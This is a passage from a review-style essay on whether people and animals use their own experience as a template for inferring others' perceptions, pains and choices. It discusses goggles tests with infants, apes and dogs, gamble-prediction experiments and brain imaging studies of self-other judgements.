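People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, are born unable to feel pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested how such people judge the pain of others. According to *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post about the experiment by Neurocritic (2006), none of the 12 patients showed discomfort when the researchers pricked or pinched them or applied heat of 50 degrees.

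In one test the patients read descriptions of events, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how painful each would be for someone else. Their ratings did not differ from those of people who feel pain. They were also about as likely as others to see pain in facial expressions.

The third test used video clips of accidents, including a fall from a skateboard and a gymnast's fall from a bar. Viewers could not see the victims' faces or hear them cry out. Here the patients gave lower ratings than the comparison group, and their ratings varied more from one patient to another. They also found the clips less upsetting.

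If the patients had used only their own responses, they would have predicted no pain in any of the tests. They have evidently learned from other people that drilling a tooth hurts and what a face in pain looks like. In the notation used earlier, their own response to injury, $f(\hat{x}_B;\theta_A)$, contributes nothing, and the whole prediction comes from the learned correction $\Delta_B$. That correction is good for pain they have heard described or can see in a face, but less good for pain that people rarely discuss, such as that of landing on one's back from a skateboard.

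The patients could usually tell from a description or a facial expression that someone was in pain. They had more trouble judging how much pain an injury would cause when nobody in the scene showed any sign of it. The second task is much closer to prediction, because predicting how badly a fall will hurt means judging the pain before the person has reacted.

The patients may have given low ratings because they had no template for pain and guessed cautiously. Or they may have used their own experience as a template, since a person who has broken bones without suffering has learned that broken bones are bearable. In the second case, the error is a mapping mismatch, and the patients went wrong because they relied too much on their own experience.

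The patients' judgements also depended on how much they tended to share other people's emotions, which Danziger and colleagues measured with a questionnaire. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents. The comparison group showed no such relationship. People who have felt pain may not need to be especially empathetic to know that a fall hurts, whereas people who haven't may have to make an effort to imagine it. Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes* quotes one man who feels no pain: "It is hard understanding pain when you don't feel it yourself."

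Danziger later scanned the brains of people with the same condition while they looked at pictures of injuries and of a face in pain. Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* reports that he expected a large difference from other people, but the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex responded similarly in both groups. The groups differed in regions along the midline of the brain, where activity was higher in the more empathetic patients but had little to do with empathy in the comparison group. Danziger suggests that the patients may relate the injuries they see to emotional pain they have felt. If so, they are still using themselves as a template, but they draw on emotional pain instead of physical pain.

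The activity in the insula and midcingulate cortex cannot have been re-creating the patients' own physical pain, because the patients have none. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions two possible explanations. The regions may respond to anything important, or the patients may activate them indirectly, by thinking about what the other person is feeling. The second explanation leaves open that people who feel pain normally activate these regions more directly, so the patients' scans cannot settle how everyone else does it.

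### Knowing about sight without seeing

People who are blind from birth allow a similar test for perception, because they have never seen but live among people who constantly act on what they see. In 2014, Jorie Koster-Hale and colleagues reported on the brain activity of blind and sighted adults who were thinking about characters in stories. In both groups, the pattern of activity in a region used to think about others' minds differed depending on whether a character had learned something by sight or by hearing. The blind participants thus kept track of the difference between seeing and hearing without having experienced both.

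Keeping track of who has seen something requires only knowing what sight does, such as that it works at a distance and that walls block it. Knowing how the thing looked to them is harder. In 2019 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to sort and order animals by appearance. The two groups largely agreed about size, shape and skin texture but disagreed about colour. This was surprising, because sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words, and blind people could have learned it from what others say. Their pattern of disagreement suggested that the blind participants had mostly worked out an animal's appearance from facts such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

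## Can infants and animals use their own experience to infer what another sees?

Blind adults can learn what sight does from other people's descriptions, but nobody can explain it to a one-year-old or a chimpanzee. If infants or chimpanzees know what someone else can see, that knowledge must be innate, or come from watching others, or come from their own experience of seeing. Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to tell these possibilities apart.

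### The trouble with behaviour rules

Suppose a chimpanzee leaves some food alone while a stronger rival faces it, and takes the food once the rival turns away. The chimpanzee may understand that the rival can no longer see the food. Or it may be following a rule based only on what it can observe, such as that rivals fight over food they are facing. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) call animals that rely on such rules "behaviour readers" and those that attribute seeing to the other animal "mind readers".

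Tests of false belief have the same weakness. A child who expects Maxi to look for his chocolate in the box may be thinking about Maxi's belief, or may only know that people search for things where they last saw them. Critics can nearly always find a rule like this, because researchers usually have to use a visible sign, such as a turned head or a closed door, to show a subject what someone has or hasn't seen.

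In 1998 Heyes proposed an experiment in which a chimpanzee would first try on two pairs of mirrored goggles. The pairs would look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims, but the chimpanzee would be able to see through only one of them. Two people would then put on the goggles, one pair each, and the chimpanzee could beg for food from either person. Since it has never watched anyone wear the goggles, it cannot have learned how their wearers behave. To pick the person who can see, it has to use its own experience of wearing them. This design and later versions of it are known as the *goggles test*.

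Daniel Povinelli's group, which doubts that apes reason about others' mental states, tested a version in which people wore buckets with see-through or opaque visors. The chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from the person who could see.

### Infants and blindfolds

The first success came from human infants. One-year-olds turn to look where an adult's head turns, even if the adult is blindfolded. *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others* (Meltzoff and Brooks, 2008) built on this finding by dividing 96 infants aged 12 months into three groups. For one group, an experimenter repeatedly held an opaque black cloth between the infant's eyes and a toy. The second group played the same game using a cloth with a window cut in it, and the third only played with the cloth as it lay on the table.

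Then, in each of four trials, the experimenter pulled a blindfold over her eyes and turned towards one of two objects. Infants scored 1 on a trial if they looked first at that object, −1 if they looked first at the other and 0 if they looked at neither. The group whose cloth had blocked their view averaged 0.12 over the four trials, compared with 0.69 for the group with the window and 0.56 for the group that had only played with the cloth.

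By 18 months, infants no longer follow a blindfolded adult's gaze, so Meltzoff and Brooks tried to get 72 infants of that age to follow it. They gave some of the infants a trick cloth that looked opaque but was transparent from close up, and these infants leaned backwards and forwards to test it. When the adult later put on a blindfold, their gaze-following scores averaged 1.04, compared with 0.12 for infants who had played with an opaque cloth and 0.33 for infants who had played with neither.

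The second experiment is stronger evidence, because nothing outside a laboratory would teach an infant that people can see through black cloth. The adult's blindfold was opaque, so the infants who followed her gaze were wrong about what she could see. This is the input error one would expect if they were relying on their own experience.

In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues tested whether infants would also use this experience to predict what someone would do. They gave 36 infants aged 18 months either opaque or trick blindfolds, then showed them all the same film. In it, a puppet put a toy in the left of two boxes, and a woman behind them put on a blindfold. The puppet took the toy away, and then the woman removed her blindfold. A light and a chime signalled that she was about to reach through one of two windows, each next to a box.

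Of the 18 infants who had worn opaque blindfolds, 14 looked first at the left window, as if they expected the woman to search where she had last seen the toy. Only 6 of the 18 who had worn trick blindfolds did so. If these infants thought she had watched the puppet remove the toy, they had no reason to expect her to search on the left.

### A model that copies itself

Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, show how an agent could use its own experience in this way. Their simulated agent first learns to turn its head. If $g$ is the place it wants to look at and $x$ is the current position of its head, it learns a rule $\pi$ that gives the right movement:

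$$a = \pi(g, x) + \text{noise}.$$

To follow another person's gaze, the agent assumes that the person uses the same rule. It then runs the rule backwards and looks for the $g$ that would have produced the head movement it observed. The first section described this reverse use of one's own mapping.

When the agent wears a blindfold, it learns a second rule, under which no movement brings the goal into view. If it uses this rule to infer a blindfolded person's goal from their movements, every goal is about equally likely, so it has no reason to look in any one direction. An agent that has never worn a blindfold keeps using the first rule and looks where the person's head is pointing, as untrained one-year-olds do.

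In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a humanoid robot that learned about blindfolds from its own experience and passed a test adapted from Senju's. These models show that applying a copy of one's own rules to others is enough to produce the infants' behaviour, but not that infants do this.

### Chimpanzees follow a masked gaze but steal carefully

Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, adapted the infant test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Instead of blindfolds, they used masks shaped like hand mirrors, some opaque and some made of fly screen that was see-through when viewed straight on. After eight minutes' experience with one kind of mask, a chimpanzee watched an experimenter hold a mask to her face and turn to the left or right.

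The chimpanzees looked to the same side as the experimenter in about 60 per cent of trials and to the other side in about 33 per cent, whichever mask they had experienced. In an earlier experiment, zoo chimpanzees followed a person's gaze about 60 per cent of the time through a window but only about 30 per cent of the time when an opaque barrier stood in the way. So the chimpanzees in Uganda treated even the opaque mask much like a window. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze takes a chimpanzee almost no effort and may be too automatic to depend on what the other individual can see.

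They therefore gave 18 chimpanzees a reason to care what an experimenter could see. The experimenter, who had been taking food away from them, sat opposite with a box on either side of her, and the chimpanzees could try to steal from one of the boxes. In the main comparison, one box had an opaque lid and the other had a screen lid. The chimpanzees had seen through the screen while the lid was open. Once it was closed, the screen looked opaque from their side, but the experimenter could still see through it. The chimpanzees preferred to steal from the box with the opaque lid, where she could not see their hands.

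Karg and colleagues also checked whether chimpanzees simply like reaching into opaque boxes, by testing them with an opaque and a transparent box when nobody was there. A sceptic could still suppose that the chimpanzees had learned to treat the screen lid as transparent, and had learned that food in transparent boxes gets taken away.

### One film, two kinds of experience

*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) combined the goggles test with a false-belief test in 47 apes in Japan and Germany (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans). An experimenter wheeled a tall frame covered with white cloth in front of each ape and spent about five minutes showing the ape objects and food, first beside the frame and then behind it. The cloth was opaque for 23 apes, while the other 24 had layered mesh that looked opaque from a distance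 but that they could see through up close.

On the day of the test, after a short reminder of the barrier, all the apes watched the same film while a camera tracked their eyes. In the film, an ape-like character called Kong hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man hurries behind the white barrier, with his legs still showing underneath. Kong moves the object to the second box, then leaves with it. The man comes back and reaches towards a point midway between the boxes for six seconds.

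An ape that thinks the man saw nothing from behind the barrier should expect him to go for the first box. An ape that thinks he saw everything should have no particular expectation, because he would know that both boxes are empty. Kano and colleagues measured how long each ape looked at the first box ($t_1$) and the second ($t_2$) while the man was reaching, and calculated

$$s = \frac{t_1 - t_2}{t_1 + t_2}.$$

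An ape that looked at the first box for two seconds and the second for one would score 1/3, and an ape with no preference would score 0.

Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the six seconds, 13 from the opaque group and 17 from the see-through group. The opaque group scored higher (p = 0.033), and its scores were reliably above zero (p = 0.019), while the see-through group's were not. However, the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first (p = 0.46). Kano and colleagues say that total looking time has given more consistent results than first looks in studies of people too, perhaps because it leaves more time for an expectation to form.

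The researchers also changed their plan during the study. They had meant to test each ape with both kinds of barrier and began with black ones, but one chimpanzee was afraid of the black barrier and the black mesh was hard to see through. They switched to white barriers and analysed only those trials. Apes already tested with a black barrier did not behave differently from the others. Even so, a p-value of 0.033 on one of two measures, from fewer than two thirds of the animals, is not strong evidence on its own.

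The opaque group's behaviour has some independent support. In 2016 the same laboratory showed apes a similar film in which the man left through a door, and they too looked more at the box where he had last seen the object. Their average score was 0.65. Without the apes that had already taken that version of the test, the opaque group in Kano and colleagues' experiment averaged 0.52, which corresponds to spending about three quarters of the looking time on the first box. The earlier film provides no such support for the comparison with the see-through group, which is what makes the experiment a goggles test.

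### Heyes's doubts about her own test

Heyes thought Senju's results with infants were inconclusive, and in 2014 she listed other explanations. The infants who had worn opaque blindfolds might have been more distracted by the woman's blindfold and missed the puppet removing the toy. They would then have looked left because they themselves thought the toy was still there. Infants might also have noticed that the blindfolds resembled cloths they knew from home. Finally, the experimenter might have behaved differently when introducing the two kinds of blindfold.

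Kano and colleagues designed their experiment with these objections in mind. Eye tracking showed that the two groups paid equal attention to the barrier and to the object's movements, which counts against distraction. They chose cloth that the apes did not usually see. At each site, the same experimenter introduced both kinds of barrier with the same movements. This last precaution is the weakest of the three because the experimenter must have known which barrier was which, but it's hard to see how slightly different handling would make an ape look longer at one particular box a day later.

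### A line of sight or an experience of seeing?

The philosopher Robert Lurz and others have argued that a behaviour reader could also pass the goggles test. An ape might learn from its own experience only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, meaning a straight, clear path from an eye to an object. It could then apply a rule that agents look for things in the last place to which they had a line of sight. This ape would use its own experience to learn about the barrier, without attributing any experience to the man.

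Meltzoff and Brooks consider three explanations for their infants' behavior. The infants might have projected their own inner experience of not seeing onto the adult. They might have learned a property of the blindfold, that one can't see through it. Or they might have learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object must be arranged for the viewer to see the object, which applies equally to oneself and to others. Meltzoff and Brooks find special merit in the third explanation. They add that even the second involves more than learning that a toy squeaks, because the infant learns something about seeing from its own experience and applies it to someone else.

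Kano and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot rule out the line-of-sight account. However, they cite another experiment that used mirrors to separate what a person could see from the direction of the person's gaze, and its results suggest that chimpanzees track more than lines of sight. They also mention a proposal by Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill that infants and animals may have a simple system for tracking where an agent last encountered an object. An ape could use such a system to predict where the man would search without representing a belief. The system should fail when an agent is mistaken about what an object is rather than where it is, and Kano and colleagues recommend testing apes on such mistakes.

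If the ape learns only that the cloth is opaque, its own experience has given it the same information as shining a torch through the cloth would. That information improves its estimate of the man's inputs, $\hat{x}_B$ in the notation used earlier. The self-as-template hypothesis also requires the ape to predict the man's action from those inputs with the same mapping $f$ that guides its own searches. The looking times fit this, but they would fit a learned rule about searching just as well.

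Meltzoff and Brooks think infants could learn what others can see from other people's behaviour as well as from their own experience. They suggest showing infants a person with a cloth over her eyes who either fumbles for objects or handles them skilfully. They think infants could tell from her behaviour whether she can see, and combine what they learn from others with what they learn from themselves.

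### Dogs that remember but do not apply

If the goggles test required only a memory of the barrier and some grasp of lines of sight, dogs should do well on it, because in earlier experiments they took account of whether a visible barrier stood between a person and an object. Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs with two tunnels, one blue and one yellow. One tunnel contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque screen. Each dog saw both screens from the experimenter's side of the room and then moved to the other side, where it could see the tunnels but not the screens.

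Before the first experiment, the researchers checked that the dogs remembered which tunnel had the transparent screen. The experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife and board, so that the dogs would want to look through that screen. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the test, 23 went to the tunnel with the transparent screen first on their first attempt. The researchers had excluded five other dogs that never looked through it.

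In the test, the experimenter looked into one of the tunnels, towards a bucket that might contain food. The dogs looked first to the side she was looking at in 60 per cent of trials, more than chance, but it made no difference whether she faced the transparent screen or the opaque one.

Because the chimpanzees had done better when stealing, Lonardo and colleagues gave another 60 dogs the chance to steal. The experimenter forbade each dog to eat either of two treats, one at the end of each tunnel, and then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. The dogs were slower to steal than when she had left the room, so her presence mattered to them. But they were no more likely to start with the treat she could not see, which was behind the opaque screen.

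In the first experiment, the dogs could use their experience of the screens to decide where they themselves should look, but they didn't use it to judge what the experimenter could see. An animal can evidently have the relevant experience without using it to infer what others see. The ape experiments cannot separate the ability to use experience for oneself from the ability to apply it to others.

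Lonardo and colleagues acknowledge that there are less interesting explanations for the dogs' failure. In the first experiment, the experimenter had put the buckets in place herself, so a dog might reasonably have thought she was looking towards a bucket she knew was there. In the second, a dog could eat both treats, with no penalty for starting with the wrong one. The curtain may also have made the experimenter seem unable to intervene. The researchers suggest repeating the tests with the screens in view. If the dogs then behaved as if the experimenter's view mattered, a lack of motivation could not explain their earlier failure.

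### Thieves who expect theft

Kano and colleagues compare their apes with two kinds of bird that hide food and steal it from one another. In 2001 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported on scrub jays that had hidden food while another jay watched. Once they were alone, only jays that had stolen food from other birds in the past moved theirs to new hiding places. Jays that had watched others hide food but had never stolen any left theirs where it was.

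In the goggles test, an animal uses its own experience to infer what another can see, whereas the jays seem to have predicted what another bird would do from what they would do with the same information. In the terms used earlier, a thieving jay attributes its own parameters, $\theta_A$, to the bird that watched. That is closer to the core of the self-as-template hypothesis than anything in the ape experiments. But the jays may also have learned a general fact from stealing, that hidden food can disappear, and a jay that knew this could protect its food without using itself as a model for the watcher.

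In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar and colleagues gave ravens a test closer to the goggles test. The birds first learned to look through a peephole into the next room. Later, while they were hiding food, a loudspeaker behind the wall played the sounds of another raven. They guarded their food as they would if a rival were watching, but only when the peephole was open. They could not have been responding to a rival's gaze, because no rival was there. Lonardo and colleagues cite critics who think the ravens may still have reasoned only about things they could perceive, such as holes, walls and lines of sight.

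### Adults who can do it but may not do it automatically

Adults can work out that someone in an opaque blindfold can't see, but researchers disagree about whether they do so automatically, when they have no reason to think about the other person's view. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann, 2023) tested 234 adults in two experiments, one online and one in a laboratory. Participants watched a film in which an object moved into one of two boxes. A woman then put on a blindfold that participants knew to be either opaque or transparent, and the object moved to the other box. The boxes then slid aside, and participants pressed a button to show which side the object was on.

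Sometimes the object turned up in the first box, where nobody who had followed its movements would expect it. If participants automatically kept track of the woman's belief, they should have noticed the object there faster when her blindfold was opaque, because she would still have thought it was in that box. In the online experiment, participants took an average of 892 milliseconds to notice the object when it was where they expected it and 939 when it was not. The woman's belief made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if her belief had no effect as if it had one. The laboratory experiment also gave evidence against the effect.

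When participants had to respond to where the woman reached, their own knowledge of the object's location affected how fast they responded, which is a case of leakage. Rothmaler and Grosse Wiesmann conclude either that earlier signs of automatic belief tracking had simpler causes, or that people don't track beliefs automatically when they have to infer them from their own experience. The online experiment is a poor test of the second possibility, because its participants learned about the blindfolds by reading. In some earlier experiments where people counted dots beside a blindfolded figure, the figure's view affected people only when the figure could see through the blindfold. In others, the blindfold made no difference.

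### Do the looking tests replicate?

Senju's experiment was based on a film that Victoria Southgate and colleagues used in 2007. Two-year-olds who watched it appeared to anticipate where someone with a false belief would search. Other laboratories have had trouble repeating that result. In one preregistered attempt, researchers including two from the original study showed the film to 160 toddlers. Only about half correctly anticipated what the actor would do, even when they did not need to consider her beliefs. If toddlers fail to anticipate simple actions in a test, we can't learn much from it about whether they understand false beliefs.

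Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report a large multi-laboratory study of a simpler distinction, between an agent who knows something and one who doesn't. The 703 adults clearly looked differently in the two cases. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions.

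*Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children* (2025) also reports a positive result. When an actor had a false belief, 34 typically developing children looked more towards the expected place, with an average score of 0.22 on the scale Kano and colleagues used (p = 0.024). When the actor's belief was true, the average was 0.10, which could have been due to chance. The two averages are not far apart, so this is modest support.

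In the first version of the 2007 film, the actor sees the object move to the second box and misses only its removal, while in the second version she misses both events. According to Kano and colleagues, attempts with people mostly reproduced the result for the first version but not the second. This may be because people tend to look at the last place the object was. In the first version, the actor also believes the object is there, so a viewer could look at the correct box without considering her belief. Kano and colleagues chose the second version as the harder test, and their apes in the opaque group looked at the first box even though the object had last been in the second.

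Senju's infants could also have passed by looking at the toy's last position, because the left-hand box was both where the toy had last been and where the blindfolded woman would search. But both groups watched the same film, so this habit alone cannot explain why only the infants given opaque blindfolds looked left. Meltzoff and Brooks measured whether infants followed an adult's gaze, so their results don't depend on anticipatory looking.

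## Do people predict others' choices with their own preferences?

The goggles test concerns what another agent can see. To predict a choice, an observer also needs some idea of what the other agent likes, and the observer's own preferences are the most convenient guide. Several studies have found that people's predictions of others' choices lean towards their own preferences. But this alone doesn't show that people make these predictions by running their own decision-making process. They might reason that other people are probably much like them, which can be a sensible inference. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to change how people make their own decisions, without those people noticing, and see whether their predictions of others' choices also change.

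### Changing how a gamble looks

Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, did this with gambles. How good an option seems depends partly on what a person has seen recently. After a run of good gambles a middling one looks poor, and after a run of bad ones it looks attractive. People presumably don't notice this effect, or they would correct for it. If they predict others with their own valuation of the options, the distortion should carry over. If they apply what they know about people, it shouldn't, because the other person hasn't seen those earlier gambles. (The design therefore also bears on the cognitive penetrability argument, which concerns whether a predictor's ignorance of psychology can affect a simulation.)

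In each trial, participants could either take 15 or 25 points for certain or gamble for more. During the first 104 trials they chose for themselves, with a small bonus at stake. One group saw mostly gambles with good odds and the other mostly gambles with poor odds. Everyone then faced the same 100 middling choices.

The researchers ran three preregistered experiments that differed in whom participants chose for in this last stage. In the control experiment, 266 people went on choosing for themselves. In the second, another 266 chose as they expected an "average, typical person" to. In the third, 199 people predicted the choices of two invented characters in turn. One was cautious, kept to the speed limit and put money into a savings account. The other sped, bet a day's income on sport and bought volatile stocks.

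A positive difference in the table means that people who had seen poor gambles accepted more of the middling ones, as the hypothesis predicts. The sizes of the differences were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Choosing for | Difference between groups (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Average person | 0.45 | < 0.001 |
| Risk-averse character | 0.59 | < 0.001 |
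| Risk-seeking character | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The direction of the bias fits a shifted valuation much better than an inference from one's own past behaviour. People who saw good gambles in the first stage accepted far more of them than the other group did, but they expected less risk-taking from the average person and the cautious character. If they had predicted others by remembering their own choices and assuming that others would do the same, they would have expected more.

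However, the bias was weaker in people's own choices, where it was not statistically significant, than in two of the three sets of predictions. If the manipulation barely changed what people chose for themselves, it is hard to see how their own valuation could have biased their predictions, and the choice data alone are not enough to tell whether it did.

### What the drift diffusion model adds

A *drift diffusion model* represents a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends when the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. Fitting the model to both choices and response times can separate several influences on a decision, including how the person values the options, how far they lean towards one before considering them, and how much evidence they require.

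In Stuchlý and colleagues' version, a chance $p$ of winning $x$ points is worth roughly $p\,x^r$, ignoring an adjustment for how people misjudge probabilities. A lower $r$ makes large prizes less attractive relative to small ones. Suppose a person chooses between 15 points for certain and an even chance of 40. With $r = 0.8$, the sure option is worth 8.7 and the gamble 9.6, so the person tends to gamble. With $r = 0.6$, the values are 5.1 and 4.6, so the person tends to take the sure option.

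In the control experiment, people who had seen poor gambles did have a higher $r$ afterwards. But they also began each decision leaning towards the safe option, which they had been choosing most of the time. The two effects opposed each other, so their choices changed little. When people predicted the average person, the difference in $r$ was larger, the leaning was weaker, and the bias was clear. The difference in $r$ also appeared when they predicted the cautious character.

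The model gave no evidence of such a difference for the risk-seeking character, but its estimate was very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.34 to 0.33, wide enough to include a shift as large as the one in people's own choices (0.07 to 0.27). So the experiment does not rule out a bias for this character.

### Why the risk-taker might be different

People's ordinary differences in risk-taking followed the same pattern. Those who gambled more when choosing for themselves also predicted more gambling by the average person (correlations of 0.24 and 0.29 in the two groups) and by the cautious character (0.42 and 0.29), but not by the risk-taker (0.09 and 0.01). Stuchlý and colleagues conclude that people use their own decision system to predict the choices of only some kinds of people.

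Similarity could explain this, since the participants were fairly cautious themselves, but an exploratory analysis gave little sign that the more cautious half relied more on their own preferences when predicting the cautious character. The risk-taker may instead have been harder to imagine. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right because they did not ask participants how similar or familiar the characters seemed.

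The positive results could also mean that the first stage changed how large the numbers and odds looked, without changing how people weigh them. Stuchlý and colleagues mention that the bias may lie in how people encode numbers. Even someone with a good theory of other people would then make wrong predictions, because they would be applying it to distorted odds (an input error). The absence of a detectable bias for the risk-taker counts against this reading, since distorted odds should affect predictions about anyone who pays attention to odds. Participants apparently did consider the odds when predicting the risk-taker, because a model in which they just accepted a fixed share of gambles did not fit best. But this argument depends on the null result for the risk-taker, which is uncertain.

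The characters were imaginary, so no prediction was right or wrong and nobody received feedback. People who can see a partner's choices can discover that the partner isn't like them.

### One's own preferences as a first guess

In *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of learning with a task called the Intentions Game. They tested 53 people without a psychiatric diagnosis and 50 with borderline personality disorder, a condition that involves unstable relationships and difficulty regulating emotions.

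In the first of the game's three phases, participants made 36 choices about how to split points with an anonymous partner, such as whether to take 5 points each or 10 for themselves and 5 for the partner. They then predicted 54 such choices by a new partner and learned after each prediction whether it was right. This partner was a computer program that the researchers had set up to choose differently from the participant about half the time. Finally, participants made another 36 choices with a third partner.

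The researchers assumed that a player values a split according to

$$U = \alpha R_{\text{self}} + \beta \max(R_{\text{self}} - R_{\text{other}},\ 0),$$

where the $R$s are the points each player gets. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much the player cares about their own points, and $\beta$ how much they like being ahead. For a player with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -6$, the even split is worth 50 and the uneven one $100 - 30 = 70$, so the player will usually take the 10 points. A player who dislikes being ahead more strongly, with $\beta = -12$, values the uneven split at only 40 and will usually choose 5 each.

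*Self-insertion* means using one's own preferences as the starting guess about someone else's. In the notation used earlier, $A$ does not simply replace $\theta_B$ with $\theta_A$. Instead, $A$ begins with a range of possible values centred on $\theta_A$,

$$p_0(\theta_B) = \mathcal{N}(\theta_A,\ \sigma^2),$$

and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing each choice $d_t$:

$$p_t(\theta_B) \propto p(d_t \mid \theta_B)\; p_{t-1}(\theta_B).$$

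The spread $\sigma$ represents how different from themselves $A$ thinks $B$ might be.

A simplified example shows how quickly learning can override the starting guess. Suppose a fair-minded player thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the partner is also fair-minded and a 20 per cent chance that the partner is competitive. Given a choice between 10 points each and 10 for themselves with only 5 for the other player, a competitive partner would choose the unequal split nine times out of ten, and a fair-minded one would choose it one time in ten. If the partner chooses the unequal split once, the probability that they are competitive rises to 69 per cent. If they choose it again, it rises to 95 per cent.

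*Social contagion* works in the opposite direction. After learning about a partner, participants shift their own preferences towards the partner's. The shift is larger if they were unsure of their own preferences and have become sure of the partner's.

Barnby and colleagues compared models that included both, one or neither of two processes: using one's own preferences to predict a partner's choices, and then shifting those preferences towards the partner's. The model with both fitted the control group best and described an estimated 59 per cent of its members. The model with neither fitted the patients best and described about 54 per cent of them. So controls tended to do both, while patients tended to keep their own preferences separate from their predictions about their partner.

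If contagion is real, predicting someone can change the template, as seemed to happen to the dart experts who watched a novice. The evidence for contagion here comes mainly from fitting the models, and simple counts of choices are less clear. Controls chose an even split over more points for themselves an average of 2.9 times out of 12 in the first phase and 2.0 times in the last. The patients' average also fell, from 5.2 to 3.8, although their preferences stay the same in the model that best fits their choices.

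### Predicting well without starting from oneself

Controls predicted their partner correctly in 77.2 per cent of trials and patients in 72.7 per cent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), but the data are compatible with anything from a one-point advantage for patients to a ten-point advantage for controls.

The patients disliked being ahead, but they began with almost neutral expectations about whether the partner liked it. They still learned to predict the partner about as well. This suggests that people don't need to start with their own preferences to predict someone else's choices.

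But self-insertion was unlikely to help in this game, because the partner agreed with the participant on only 49 per cent of choices. A participant who always predicted their own choice would have done no better than chance. Any success the controls had came from learning, and many of them must have had to overcome their starting guess. With more similar partners, the controls might have had an advantage. Barnby and colleagues cite earlier work in which people predicted more accurately when their partner had similar social values.

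The patients may still have used themselves as a starting point. Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that one can also describe them as starting from their own preferences with very little confidence (a large $\sigma$), which would lead to much the same behaviour as not starting from those preferences at all.

All four models assume that participants predict the partner with the same utility function that guides their own choices. The model that fitted the patients best changes only the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in that function. The experiment therefore tests whether people assume that others share their preferences, $\theta_A$, but not whether they reuse the process $f$ that turns preferences into choices. The patients could have stopped assuming that the partner shared their preferences and still used their own $f$ to predict the partner's choices.

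### Judging similar and dissimilar strangers

If people use themselves as a template for predicting some people but not others, their brains might work differently in the two cases. Mitchell, Macrae and Banaji (2006), in *Dissociable Medial Prefrontal Contributions to Judgments of Similar and Dissimilar Others*, looked for such a difference in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead where the two halves of the brain meet. Its lower, or ventral, part is often active when people think about themselves.

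Fifteen students in Boston read about two strangers, a liberal student in the Northeast and a conservative Christian student in the Midwest. In a brain scanner, they judged how each stranger would answer questions such as whether they looked forward to going home for Thanksgiving, and also gave their own answers. Afterwards, a timed sorting task measured how readily they associated each stranger with words such as "me" and "mine".

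The ventral part was more active when students judged the stranger they associated more with themselves, and a dorsal (upper) part was more active for the other stranger. When students gave a stranger the same answer as themselves, ventral activity was about the same as when they answered for themselves, and it was lower when the answers differed. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that people consult their own opinions to judge people similar to themselves.

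The comparison has two weaknesses. First, few of the students were clearly conservative. Three placed themselves on the conservative side of the scale, and the seven whom the researchers classed as dissimilar from the liberal stranger were on average only 13 milliseconds faster at pairing themselves with the conservative than with the liberal. Second, students also felt more positive about the stranger who resembled them, and ventral activity was about as closely related to this liking (r = 0.58) as to similarity (r = 0.54). Mitchell and colleagues reply that dorsal activity was related to similarity but not significantly to liking.

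Later work supports the dorsal half of the division better than the ventral half. According to the review *Three Ways in Which Midline Regions Contribute to Self-Evaluation*, studies have consistently found that dorsal activity rises as people judge a stranger to be less like themselves. One explanation, known as anchoring and adjustment, is that the region helps people adjust away from their own answer. For the ventral part, similarity may matter less than closeness, since *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing* reports that this part responds more to friends than to strangers.

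Some studies don't fit the ventral half at all. In *The neural basis of shared preference learning*, no region was more active when people watched the choices of someone with similar preferences than when they watched those of someone with different ones. In *The dorsomedial prefrontal cortex computes task-invariant relative subjective value*, both the ventral and the dorsal parts were more active when people chose for someone with dissimilar preferences than when they chose for themselves, but no region was more active when they chose for someone with similar preferences. However, the similar and dissimilar partners appeared in different tasks, one about gambles and the other about waiting for money, so the task could explain the difference.

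### Choosing for someone else

In most experiments, people carry out their own choices and only imagine other people's. A brain region that seems to specialise in oneself might therefore actually specialise in choices one is about to act on. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, separated these two possibilities. From 87 volunteers they selected 20 and paired each patient person with an impatient one. Everyone learned their partner's preferences and then, in a scanner, chose between a small sum soon and a larger sum later. In some blocks they chose for themselves, and in others they chose as their partner would have, with real money at stake for both.

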